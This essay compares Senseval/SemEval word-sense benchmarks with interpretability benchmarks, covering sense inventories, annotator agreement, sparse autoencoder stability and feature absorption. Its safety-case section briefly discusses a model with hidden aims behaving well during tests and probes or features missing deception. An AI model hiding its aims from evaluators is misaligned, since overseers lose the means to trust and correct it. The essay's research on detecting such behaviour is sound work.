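# Designing interpretability benchmarks: lessons from word sense disambiguation competitions

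## Word senses, model internals and safety cases

Word sense disambiguation (WSD) is the task of choosing which listed meaning of a word applies in a given context. Researchers had been writing WSD programs for forty years when, in 1998, they began comparing them in public competitions, first called Senseval and later SemEval. To run the competitions, they had to decide what counts as a meaning and whose answers count as correct, and both questions were hard. Researchers in interpretability, who study what happens inside an AI model as it computes, now face much the same choices in building benchmarks for their own methods. Their choices may matter more, because a developer can cite an interpretability result as evidence that a system is safe to release. No published work appears to compare the two fields systematically, although at least one paper uses ambiguous words to test an interpretability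 method.

WSD is easy for some words. The computational linguist Adam Kilgarriff, who coordinated the first competition, gave the example of *pike* in his 1998 paper about it, *SENSEVAL*. The word can mean a fish or a medieval weapon. In one of his sentences a cook serves pike with carp and lavish trimmings, and in another soldiers use the pike against cavalry, so two or three neighbouring words are enough to identify the sense. *Application* is harder. It can mean the document that someone fills in or the process of applying, and in one of Kilgarriff's sentences a student learns that an application for financial help has failed. Either the form or the whole request might have failed, and the writer may not have had a particular one in mind. Nobody knew at the time what share of words were like *pike* and what share were like *application*.

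### What a competition needs

Competitions like Senseval are shared tasks, in which many teams run their systems on the same data under the same scoring. The organisers need an inventory of word senses, a gold standard, a scoring rule and test data that no team has seen.

An inventory is the fixed list of categories a benchmark scores against, which for WSD is usually the set of senses in a dictionary. Kilgarriff (1998), in *Gold Standard Datasets for Evaluating Word Sense Disambiguation Programs*, contrasted this with part-of-speech tagging, where programs label words as nouns, verbs and so on. Grammarians had refined those labels over many years, and hardly anyone disputes them. Each word, however, has its own set of senses, and the only authority for that set is a particular edition of a particular dictionary. No two dictionaries divide up a language in the same way, so the competition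 organisers chose theirs on largely practical grounds, such as whether they could get it in electronic form without legal trouble and whether it would favour one team.

The gold standard is the set of answers that organisers treat as correct when they score systems. In WSD, people produce it by reading each sentence and picking a sense. Kilgarriff, in *No-bureaucracy evaluation*, wanted at least two people on every item, both to catch slips and because frequent disagreement suggests that the categories do not suit the task. When researchers met in Washington in 1997 to discuss a first competition, the computer scientists wanted to treat the dictionary as fixed data. Those with experience of dictionary-making replied that lexicographers write dictionaries to explain words to people, and that annotators should be free to revise an entry when it did not fit the sentences. A changing set of senses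 makes it very difficult to build a program. But annotators on an earlier project, SemCor, had found that when they could not make sense of a distinction in the dictionary, they chose between the two senses arbitrarily.

The simplest scoring rule gives one point for the exact sense and nothing for any other. Philip Resnik and David Yarowsky, whose proposals at the Washington meeting led to Senseval, thought this too crude. Kilgarriff reports that they wanted partial credit for answers close to the right sense. If *bank* means a sandbank, for example, "river bank" is closer than the financial sense. Programs may also leave items unanswered, so organisers usually report both precision, the share of a program's answers that are right, and recall, the share of all items that it gets right. A program that answers 80 items out of 100 and gets 60 right has a precision of 75% and a recall of 60%.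 Later WSD tasks report F1, which combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or about 67% here.

The test sentences have to be new to every team. In 1998 the best-known resource was SemCor, 250,000 words of text hand-tagged with word senses. Using it would have saved much work, but it was free to download and many teams had already used it. For English the organisers instead used Hector, a set of hand-tagged sentences from a dictionary project of Oxford University Press and the computer company Digital. No WSD team had worked with Hector, so none had what Kilgarriff called a "home advantage". The drawback was that the organisers also had to use Hector's dictionary entries as the sense inventory.

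### From Senseval to SemEval

WSD competitions come in two forms. For a lexical-sample task, organisers pick a few dozen words and annotators tag many sentences containing each one. For an all-words task, annotators tag every content word in a running text. In the English tasks of 2001, the lexical sample had 73 words and 12,939 tagged instances, or about 177 per word, while the all-words task had 1,082 words and 2,473 instances, a little over two per word. Kilgarriff preferred the lexical sample for the first competition. He argued that most of an annotator's effort goes into understanding the dictionary entry, and that after one close reading the annotator can tag a whole batch of sentences. Some programs also needed preparation for each word and could hardly have entered an all-words task. The all-words form is closer to what a program would meet in ordinary text, and it became the basis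 of the test sets that researchers reused longest.

Senseval-1 in 1998 had 25 teams and tasks in English, French and Italian. Senseval-2 in 2001 had 35 teams and more than 90 systems across twelve languages, by Kilgarriff's count. Senseval-3 in 2004 added tasks that went beyond single words, such as working out who did what to whom in a sentence. These tasks soon outnumbered word sense disambiguation tasks, and from 2007 the series was called SemEval, short for semantic evaluation.

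The last of the large all-words tasks, *SemEval-2015 Task 13* (Moro and Navigli, 2015), used four documents in parallel English, Spanish and Italian versions: two about medicines, the manual of a graph calculator, and a discussion of unemployment and older workers. It took its word senses from BabelNet, which was built by automatically merging WordNet, Wikipedia and several other resources. WordNet is the lexical database from Princeton that most English WSD research uses as its dictionary.

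The English all-words test sets used different file formats, annotation guidelines and editions of WordNet, so a system could appear to improve for reasons unrelated to its method. Raganato, Camacho-Collados and Navigli (2017), in *Word Sense Disambiguation*, merged five of them. They converted the files to one format and moved every label to WordNet 3.0, automatically where the mapping between editions was certain and by hand elsewhere. They then ran the same software over all the texts to identify parts of speech and dictionary forms. The merged collection has 7,253 annotations.

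| Test set | Annotations after merging | Original WordNet edition | Average number of candidate senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senseval-2 (2001) | 2,282 | 1.7 | 5.4 |
| Senseval-3 (2004) | 1,850 | 1.7.1 | 6.8 |
| SemEval-2007 | 455 | 2.1 | 8.5 |
| SemEval-2013 | 1,644 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| SemEval-2015 | 1,022 | 3.0 | 5.5 |

The series returned to word senses in 2026 with a different task. *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (2026), an entrant's report, contrasts it with the traditional requirement to choose a single correct sense. Systems read a five-sentence story containing an ambiguous word and predict how plausible people find one given sense, on a scale from 1 to 5. Five people rated each item. According to *SwanNLP at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (2026), one of the two main measures counts a prediction as accurate if it lies within a standard deviation of the average rating, so systems have more room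 for error on items where the raters disagreed more.

### Four ways of looking inside a model

A language model turns each word or word fragment of its input into a long list of numbers and rewrites that list layer by layer. These numbers are the model's activations. A single unit of the network, a neuron, often responds to several things that seem unrelated, so researchers look instead for features. A feature is a direction in the activations, or an entry in a learned dictionary, that they take to stand for one concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines the term more strictly, requiring that a feature both predict the presence of the concept and be causally relevant, so that strengthening or suppressing it changes behaviour connected with the concept.

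A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. For example, to find out whether a model's activations encode that a sentence is in the past tense, they run labelled sentences through the model, record the activations at one layer, train a simple classifier to predict the label, and test it on held-out sentences. A high score shows that a classifier can extract the information from the activations, but the model may not use it. Barez and colleagues therefore class probing as correlational unless researchers also intervene on the model.

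A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary, and it learns the dictionary at the same time. For an activation *h*, an encoder produces a list of coefficients *z*, most of them zero, and a decoder combines them with the dictionary *D* to give an approximation, *h* ≈ *Dz*. In its standard form, training minimises

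‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises the total size of the coefficients, which drives most of them to zero. The number λ sets the balance between the two. The dictionary usually has several times as many entries as *h* has numbers, and the entries come without names. To name one, a person or another language model reads the passages on which it is most active and proposes a description.

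Circuit discovery studies a model's computation more than its representations. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out some behaviour. A much-studied example is indirect object identification, where the model has to continue a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom went out, Tom gave the key to" with the name Anna. Researchers collect prompts that call for the behaviour, then disable or overwrite parts of the model to see which ones matter. They count the search as a success if the parts they keep recover the whole model's performance on those prompts. Newer work uses SAE-style features as the components and traces how they lead to the answer on a single prompt.

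In supervised alignment of a hidden variable, the researcher first hypothesises a small program that would produce the model's behaviour, with a named intermediate value. For a model that compares two numbers, the value might be "the first number is larger". Training then searches for the part of the activations that plays this role. To test a candidate, the researcher copies that part from one input into the model's run on another and checks whether the answer changes as the program predicts. The best-known version is distributed alignment search (DAS). Barez and colleagues consider DAS and probes more direct tools than SAEs when the researcher already knows which concept to look for, and they recommend SAEs mainly for finding out what features exist.

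### Why a safety case might cite such a result

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Regulators and companies in nuclear power and aviation have long relied on them. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In their illustration, one objective is to keep the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The arguments must show that the developer has met the objective, and the reader assumes the system is unsafe until they succeed. The scope states the conditions under which the case holds, such as a particular way of giving the public access. Typically, the developer writes the case before a major decision such as a release, someone else reviews it, and it then goes to the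 decision-maker. Buhl and colleagues favour the approach, but they acknowledge critics who say it creates a false sense of assurance, and they concede that there is little empirical evidence on whether it works.

The evidence a developer needs depends on how it argues that a system is safe. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues distinguish four arguments: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, control measures would stop it, it is trustworthy although it could do harm, or, for much more powerful systems, credible AI advisers vouch for it. Ordinary testing can support the first argument while systems are weak, but it gets harder to rely on as they improve, because failing to find a capability never quite proves that it is absent. Trustworthiness is even harder to establish from outside, since a model with hidden aims might behave well throughout the tests. Barez and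 colleagues name both situations among those where researchers most need to look inside the model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) accordingly lists mechanistic evidence, which explains a model's behaviour, as a separate type alongside test results and expert judgment.

It is unclear whether current interpretability methods are reliable enough to support a safety case. Barez and colleagues point out that an analysis may find one mechanism behind a behaviour and miss others, which makes it harder to prove that something is absent. If a developer reports that a probe detected no deception, a reviewer will want to know how often the probe misses deception when it is present. Measuring that requires a benchmark of cases where the answer is known.

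### How far the comparison holds

The two fields are most alike in that benchmark designers have to pick a list of categories that other competent people would dispute. Kilgarriff remarked that the question of what a word sense is has a long history and no simple answer. Barez and colleagues similarly advise SAE users to treat the features as one valid approximate decomposition of the activations and to avoid calling them the true ones, partly because training the same SAE from a different random start can yield a substantially different dictionary. The parallel is an inference from two separate literatures, but *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) comes close to drawing it. The paper evaluates SAEs on pairs of sentences that share an ambiguous word. It treats the *space* where astronauts walk and the *space* between someone's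 teeth as different meanings, but groups the latter with an open *space* in the jungle. A lexicographer could object to that grouping, and an SAE with separate features for clearings and gaps would presumably lose a point for a distinction that a finer dictionary might draw.

The comparison is much weaker for the gold standard. An English speaker can read a sentence containing *pike* and say which meaning the word has, usually from about five words of context. Two people may disagree about *application*, but both can see the evidence. Nobody can read an activation in this way. A benchmark can use annotators' labels for the text that went into the model, but it then depends on an assumption that WSD never needed, that the model divides up the text as the annotators do, and it may not. Barez and colleagues allow that a network may consistently use concepts that people have no words for, which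 no annotator would think to list. Some recent methods translate activations into ordinary language, but a reader can tell only whether the resulting description makes sense, not whether it is true of the activation.

Unlike the WSD organisers, interpretability researchers can change an activation and watch what the model does. Annotators could not remove the fish sense of *pike* and see what happened to the sentence. If a model stops refusing harmful requests when researchers suppress a feature labelled "refusal", that supports the label, whether or not annotators agree with it. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, because the label may be wrong or the model may also hold the same information elsewhere. Barez and colleagues caution that even a direction that steers refusal may be only one of several ways the model represents it.

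## Comparing inventories: lists of senses and lists of features

### Hector and WordNet

In Senseval-1, four of the seventeen systems used a different list of senses from the benchmark's. The benchmark took its English senses from the Hector dictionary, whose lexicographers had written each entry while tagging every occurrence of the word in a corpus of 17 million words, so the senses fitted the test sentences unusually well. The four systems gave their answers in WordNet senses, and the organisers supplied a table to convert them. In *English SENSEVAL*, Kilgarriff and Rosenzweig (2000) were not satisfied with the table because it had gaps and sometimes linked one sense to several others or one group of senses to another group. They report that the scores of all four systems suffered substantially.

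The verb *absorb* shows how such mismatches arise. Rumshisky and Batiukova (2008), in *Polysemy in verbs*, point out that a lexicographer can separate absorbing a substance, such as oil, from absorbing energy, such as heat, and may or may not treat absorbing an impact as a separate sense. Suppose that one dictionary groups impact with energy, while another groups energy with substances and lists impact separately. If a program correctly chooses "energy or impact" from the first dictionary, that answer could correspond to either sense in the second, and no table can settle which. The program may then lose a point for a distinction that its own dictionary does not make. A low score for one of the WordNet systems could therefore reflect poor disambiguation, poor conversion, or both.

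The computer scientist Yorick Wilks, who had worked on WSD since the 1960s, thought the problem was general. Researchers who prefer different sets of part-of-speech labels mostly agree that one set can be mapped onto another, with each broad label covering several narrow ones. In *Is Word Sense Disambiguation just one more NLP task?*, Wilks observed that researchers had no such agreement about the senses in different dictionaries.

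### A fixed list or a revisable one

Computer scientists and lexicographers argued at the 1997 planning meeting over whether to let annotators change the dictionary. A fixed list makes programs easier to build, and it also lets a team compare this year's score with last year's.

The argument for a revisable list was about validity. If a dictionary entry draws a distinction that does not fit the sentences, annotators will disagree, and the programs' scores will partly measure the entry's faults. As Kilgarriff put it, without high agreement "the gold standard was fool's gold". Repairing entries also looked manageable, since the plan at the time covered only 200 test words a year.

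SemCor's history supported the lexicographers. The project originally planned to leave WordNet unchanged, but its taggers made arbitrary choices, so it gave them a way to report problems to WordNet's editors. For Senseval-1, Kilgarriff likewise planned to let the lexicographers start from Hector's analysis of each word and improve it where necessary.

A possible compromise is to revise the list during a trial and then freeze it. Rumshisky and Batiukova did this for 20 verbs. They drafted senses from the nouns that typically accompany each verb, tested them on 100 instances, revised them, and then gave annotators 200 sentences per verb. Some cases still fell between senses. *Launch* can mean propelling an object into air or water, or beginning an endeavour, and launching a ship can be either. In a sentence about concluded purchase negotiations, one annotator labelled *conclude* as "finish"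 and the other as "reach an agreement".

Annotators could also agree because a definition was too general. One sense of *acquire* was defined roughly as "become associated with something" because it had to cover acquiring a customer. Both annotators picked it for a sentence in which Russia acquires a coastline, although the list had a more suitable sense about coming to own property. The trial gave programs a stable target, but the list still depended on choices about where to split senses. Rumshisky and Batiukova themselves consider every such choice arbitrary to some extent.

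### Whether senses exist without a purpose

Kilgarriff had made a more radical argument in his 1997 paper *I Don't Believe in Word Senses*. A lexicographer starts with citations, which are examples of a word in use, sorts similar ones into groups and writes a definition for each group. He argued that the citations are the basic facts and the groups depend on the lexicographer's purpose, so nobody can say how many senses a word has without specifying a purpose. A general-purpose dictionary therefore does not supply the list of senses that every language program needs.

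In translation, for example, English *drug* can become *drogue* or *médicament* in French, so a program that translates into French has to tell the two senses apart. It wouldn't need to if the target language had one word for both.

Wilks replied to this kind of scepticism, partly in response to a 1993 paper by Kilgarriff. He argued that Kilgarriff's figures showed only that most words have some contexts in which people cannot assign a sense, which is compatible with people succeeding nearly all the time. He thought vague boundaries between senses added no special difficulty, because any system that sorts uses into categories needs a threshold somewhere. He also thought that if listing senses were a mistake, dictionaries would systematically mislead their users, but people keep buying them, which suggests that they don't.

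These are good arguments that people can use sense lists and find them helpful, but they do not really answer the point about purpose. People buy dictionaries for particular reasons, and a learner and a translator may benefit most from different divisions of the same word. A stronger reply is that a list can depend on a purpose without being arbitrary. If the purpose is French translation, a list that merges the two senses of *drug* is wrong. On this view, a benchmark designer can still defend an inventory, but only by saying what it is for.

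Wilks pointed out that people use words in new senses, and annotators cannot label a sense that is missing from their list. He concluded that this puts an upper bound on WSD scores. His group claimed about 90% correct on all the content words of a text and did not expect to do much better. The problem is smaller with broad categories. If the labels include "animal" and "person", an annotator can label the first use of *pig* for a human being without adding to the list. A partial remedy for fine-grained lists is to let annotators reject every sense, as the Senseval-1 lexicographers could by marking a use "unassignable". The organisers can then count how often the inventory fails, although the label does not record what the new sense is.

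Wilks also noticed that some programs grouped uses of a word into their own clusters without a dictionary. These programs could not enter Senseval, because their categories had no names and nobody could have labeled the test sentences with them beforehand. SAEs raise the same problem because they also produce a list of categories that nobody wrote.

### The same data, different features

Many researchers hoped that this learned list would turn out to be the right one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call such a list canonical, meaning that it is unique (there is only one), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (its features do not break down into smaller ones).

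Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested uniqueness by training SAEs on the same model and the same text, in the same order, and varying only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They then matched the features of two SAEs one-to-one to maximize the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Each feature has an encoder direction and a decoder direction, and they counted a feature as shared if both directions led to the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs trained on the small model Pythia 160M, with 32,768 features each, shared 42% of their features. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared 30%.

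Training more SAEs reduced the share of unshared features only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a given SAE still appeared in none of the others. Many unshared features looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but the feature matched to it in the other SAE responded to fragments of longer words. A researcher who searches a single SAE for a concept may therefore miss it only because of the random seed.

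Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a more reassuring picture. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and, for each feature in a chosen SAE, calculated

*p* = (number of other SAEs containing a similar feature) / 95

with the same threshold of 0.7. The average was about 0.75. Roughly half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about a tenth reappeared in 5% or fewer. The unstable features also mattered less. Removing them harmed the SAE's reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to allow for their lower activity. Unstable features tended to respond to the surface of the text: the word "substring" occurred in 39% of their automatic descriptions, against 11% for stable features.

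Most of these SAEs were TopK SAEs, which keep the *k* largest coefficients for each activation and set the rest to zero. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three SAEs at each of three values of *k* and found that the share of stable features fell from 64% at *k* = 64 to 56% at 128 and 3% at 256. At *k* = 256 most features were hardly ever active, but even among the active ones only about 16% were stable.

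| Study | Model and number of features | What counts as finding a feature again | Share found again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, 32,768 | Same partner by encoder and decoder, in one other run | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, about 131,000 | Same partner by encoder and decoder, in one other run | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384, *k* = 64 | Similar decoder direction in at least 95% of 95 other runs | 52% |
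| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M, 8,192, *k* = 64 | Similar decoder direction in both of two other runs | 64% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M, 8,192, *k* = 256 | Similar decoder direction in both of two other runs | 3% |

The studies use different models, dictionary sizes and matching rules, so their percentages are not directly comparable. They all kept the training text in the same order across seeds, which Lim and colleagues think probably makes features easier to match. Agreement between SAEs trained on differently ordered text could well be lower.

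The share of stable features also depends on the type of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81% of features were stable in a standard SAE, which uses a penalty instead of a fixed *k*, compared with 52% in a TopK SAE of about the same sparsity. But the standard SAE reconstructed the activations less accurately, capturing 83% of their variance compared with 89%. Someone who chooses an SAE for its reconstruction may therefore get a less reproducible inventory.

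A true list of features could exist even if some of the features SAEs find are unstable. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features, of which 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly on every run, but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs found roughly the same plane but described it with axes that differed from run to run. In GPT-2, the unstable features from different runs also lay in similar subspaces, the higher-dimensional equivalent of that plane. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that this explains every unstable feature.

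Stability also doesn't prove that a feature is real, since all the runs share a training objective and could share its distortions. But it is still a useful check. When the same researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, the share of stable features fell sharply, yet the automatic descriptions of features could still score well. The check may also come to need less computation, because Lim and colleagues predicted which features were stable from six statistics of a single run. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their method ranked the stable one higher about 87% of the time.

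The result about subspaces suggests that interpretability benchmarks could repeat the trouble with Hector and WordNet. If a benchmark took one SAE's features as its inventory, a method that found the same subspace but chose different axes would score poorly, much as the WordNet systems did. None of these studies draws the comparison, but it follows from the geometry. A designer could reduce the penalty by scoring whole subspaces where individual features are unstable, but would then be unable to say which single feature stands for which concept.

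### Larger dictionaries, splitting and absorption

To test whether SAEs are complete, Leask and colleagues moved features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. A feature that improves the smaller SAE's reconstruction adds missing information, while one that worsens it duplicates information already there. When they compared two GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 features, 657 of the larger one's features, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in the smaller one. Such features tended to improve the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE was incomplete. The experiment cannot show that every larger SAE would also be incomplete, although reconstruction error was still falling at the largest size they trained, 98,304 features.

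Other features in a larger SAE are finer versions of those in a smaller one, which researchers call feature splitting. The standard example, given in *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), is a feature for mathematics that divides into algebra, geometry and so on. Chanin and colleagues also found an SAE with separate features for words beginning with a small *l* and a capital *L*. To detect such cases, they built a classifier from the single best feature for a letter, added the next best, and looked for a jump in accuracy. The second feature helped considerably for *L* but made little difference for *N*. They do not consider splitting necessarily a problem, since either the coarser or the finer division may be more useful depending on the context. Lexicographers face the same choice when they decide whether to lump two uses of a word together or split them.

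However, the extra features in a larger SAE can be combinations of simpler features rather than finer distinctions. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six features and use two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE can learn all nine combinations and use only one, which the training objective rewards because fewer features are active. To test whether real features were such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of the first. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital *E*. A language model given only descriptions of the parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

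This is good evidence that many features are not atomic, but the parts may not be the true units either. They accounted for only 55% of the variance in the original directions, and they came from another SAE whose size also had to be chosen. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist and advise researchers to try several SAE sizes and keep the one that suits the task. This advice is close to Kilgarriff's view of word senses.

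Absorption is a more serious fault. Chanin and colleagues describe an SAE with a feature that seems to mean "starts with S". It is active on most words beginning with that letter but not on *short*, which has its own feature. Ideally both features would be active on *short*, but the training objective favours using one feature where one is enough. The *short* feature therefore takes on some of the "starts with S" direction, and the general feature stays off. A dictionary would have a similar fault if it defined a bird as any feathered animal except a robin because *robin* had its own entry.

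To confirm that the *short* feature carried the information about spelling, the researchers switched it off, and the model favoured the correct first letter much less strongly. After they removed only the "starts with S" component from the feature, switching the feature off no longer had this effect. They found absorption in every SAE they examined, including hundreds that other researchers had released, and wider and sparser SAEs had more of it. No SAE matched an ordinary probe at identifying first letters.

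Chanin and colleagues also reproduced the fault in artificial data with four known features. When the four occurred independently, the SAE recovered them all. When one occurred only in the presence of another, the general feature developed the same kind of hole. The SAE missed a correct list that existed, so absorption is evidence about the method and does not show that models lack a natural set of features. The hole matters for safety work either way, because a feature labelled "deception" might be active on every example a researcher inspects but inactive on a specific kind of deception that has its own feature.

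SAE features can still be a better inventory than the neurons they replace. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measured how distinctly each unit responds to different labelled categories, on a scale from 0 to 1. On four kinds of news story, neurons in Gemma 2 2B scored 0.37 on average, features in a 16,000-feature SAE 0.65 and features in a 65,000-feature SAE 0.71. Some of the gain may come from the scoring rule, which gives the maximum score to any unit that is active for only one category, as sparse features more often are. Interventions also favoured SAE features when the researchers used their own method of partly suppressing a category. Working on features was then more precise than working on neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons, but with the cruder method of switching units off altogether, it was more precise in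 only 19 of 40. Because people had chosen the categories in advance, these results show that SAE features are useful for particular purposes, but do not bear on whether the features are canonical.

### Ambiguous words as a test

Two studies use the original WSD material to test whether SAEs separate the meanings of a word. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* uses 1,112 pairs of sentences, half with the same meaning of a shared word and half with different meanings. For each sentence, it records the SAE's most active feature at that word. The SAE is right about a pair if the two features match when the meanings match and differ when the meanings differ. Accuracy rose with the number of SAE features and levelled off at about 64 times the number of dimensions in the activation. Standard SAEs had higher F1 scores than TopK SAEs, although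 TopK SAEs were better at reconstruction.

The standard kind was also more reproducible across seeds, so two different tests favour it over the kind that reconstructs activations better. The ambiguous-word test has limitations, though. By default the researchers trained their SAEs on text from the same dataset as the test pairs, so the ranking may not hold for SAEs trained on general text. They also acknowledge that the most active feature may have nothing to do with the word's meaning. And an SAE with random features did as well as possible on the pairs with different meanings, because it almost never gave the same answer twice. The researchers therefore recommend using all their measures together.

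Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, took 407 ambiguous words from SemCor and compared a model's activations across four kinds of sentence pair. The two sentences could share both the word and its sense, the word alone, the sense alone (through a synonym) or neither. The researchers measured the similarity of the activations for each kind of pair and calculated

*R* = (word alone − sense alone) / (both − neither)

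A positive *R* means that sharing a word makes activations more alike than sharing a meaning does. *R* was positive at every layer of all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In GPT-2 it fell from 0.74 at the first layer to 0.29 at the last, so the influence of the word's form weakened with depth.

They then examined SAEs for GPT-2 and Pythia 410M. Of the features active on a tested word (not of the whole dictionary), between 18 and 36% responded about equally to both senses, depending on the model and layer. A GPT-2 SAE with 128,000 features did no better than one with 32,000. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that features that respond to both senses represent a word form and that researchers should not mistake them for concepts.

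The measurements do not quite establish this. A feature for plural nouns should respond equally to river banks and high-street banks, but it would count as blending senses. The paper's most striking example is a feature that is active on nearly half of all inputs and responds about equally to both senses of 232 different words, among them *foot*, *church* and *kick*. Such a feature can hardly identify any particular word, and it may track something more general, such as grammar or position in the sentence.

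Neither study can show that a canonical inventory exists, because both take their senses from people and test whether the model's features match them. A mismatch might mean that the SAE has failed, that the model divides the word differently, or that the list of senses is poor. Intervention narrows down these explanations a little. When Ait Hou and Hwa disabled GPT-2 neurons that favoured one sense of a word, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by 2.62 on sentences with that sense and by 0.10 on sentences with the other. For neurons that favoured the other sense, the effect was in the same direction but smaller, at 0.55. The model therefore uses something like the dictionary's distinction, at least for the words they tested. They chose senses that were far apart in WordNet, so the result applies to words like *pike* but is weak evidence about words like *application*, whose senses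 are closer together.

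## How far human annotators agree

### Raw agreement and kappa

Two careful readers may assign different senses to *application* in the same sentence. To measure how often this happens, researchers have two annotators label the same sentences independently, then calculate the share that received the same label. This share, called raw agreement, can be misleading when one sense is much more common than the others. If nine in ten uses of a word have the same sense, an annotator who always chose that sense without reading the sentences would match a careful annotator about 90% of the time.

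Kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the raw agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected if the annotators had picked labels at random in the proportions they actually used. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Suppose two annotators each give sense A to 90 of 100 sentences and sense B to the other 10, and they agree on 88. By chance they would both choose A 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both choose B 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so *P*ₑ is 0.82 and kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. Each annotator used sense B ten times, but they both chose it for only four sentences, which the 88% raw agreement hides.

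Kappa depends on how researchers estimate chance agreement. In *The SENSEVAL–3 English Lexical Sample Task*, Mihalcea, Chklovski and Kilgarriff report a raw agreement of about 67% for one of the 2004 Senseval tasks. They calculated a kappa of 0.58 by taking chance agreement to be 0.20, because the words had about five senses each. They also calculated kappa word by word, assuming that some senses are much more common than others, and got 0.35. The lower value is more realistic because common words usually have a dominant sense.

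### Experiments with different results

SemCor's annotators and a group at DSO National Laboratories in Singapore had separately labelled many of the same sentences with WordNet senses. Ng, Lim and Foo (1999), in *A Case Study on Inter-Annotator Agreement for Word Sense Disambiguation*, compared the labels on 30,315 of these sentences, each containing one of 191 common nouns and verbs. The two groups agreed on 57%, and the average kappa was 0.317, far below the paper's benchmark of 0.8 for good agreement. Ng (2000), in *Collaborative effort*, a message to a mailing list, added that the most frequent sense of each word accounted for 53.2% of the sentences. Always choosing that sense would therefore have matched the labels almost as often as the two groups matched each other. The gap was larger for the half of the words with a less dominant sense, where agreement exceeded this baseline by 10%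 for nouns and 16% for verbs.

To improve on earlier projects, most of which had used students, the Senseval-1 organisers hired professional lexicographers and encouraged them to give several labels when a choice was hard. Two or three lexicographers labelled each sentence, and another settled any differences. The organisers then repeated the procedure on 1,057 sentences for four words of varying difficulty, using two lexicographers who had not seen the data. The new final answers matched the original ones 95% of the time, which Kilgarriff and Rosenzweig took as validation of the whole enterprise.

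The 95% and the 57% measure different things, however. Ng and colleagues' 57% compares the labels of two separate projects, with nobody to settle the differences. The 95% from Senseval-1 compares two sets of answers after arbitration, which should have removed many slips. The Senseval-1 figure is the better guide to whether the gold standard is reproducible, but it is less useful for estimating how often two people reading the same sentence choose the same sense.

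Snyder and Palmer (2004), in *The English All-Words Task*, report annotator agreement for Senseval-3. Two annotators labelled 2,212 words in two newspaper articles and a piece of fiction, and a third person settled their differences. Before that, the two agreed on about 72.5% of the words overall, with 67.8% for verbs, 74.9% for nouns and 78.5% for adjectives. The disagreements were concentrated in a small group of words, and 62% of the distinct words had none. *National* was among the words with the most disagreement. In six of its seven uses, one annotator chose a sense about the interests of a particular nation and the other chose a sense about a whole nation. Snyder and Palmer think the first sense contrasts with *international* and the second with *local*, but the dictionary definitions do not explain this, so the annotators had to work it out.

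The choice of sentences can evidently affect agreement as much as the choice of annotators. *Word Sense Disambiguation using Optimised Combinations of Knowledge Sources* suggests an "expertise effect", in which some people, such as lexicographers, can reliably make finer distinctions than others. But Snyder and Palmer's annotators, who had advanced degrees in linguistics and experience with WordNet, fell well short of 95% agreement. The two undergraduates who labelled verbs for Rumshisky and Batiukova reached 95%, because the calculation left out any sentence that either of them had marked as unclear or as fitting more than one sense.

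By contrast, a recent experiment used only difficult sentences. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) describes lexEN, a corrected version of a standard WSD test set. Three professional lexicographers independently reviewed 363 items, choosing from all the WordNet senses of each word. All three picked the same sense for only 35.5% of the items, and Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.537.

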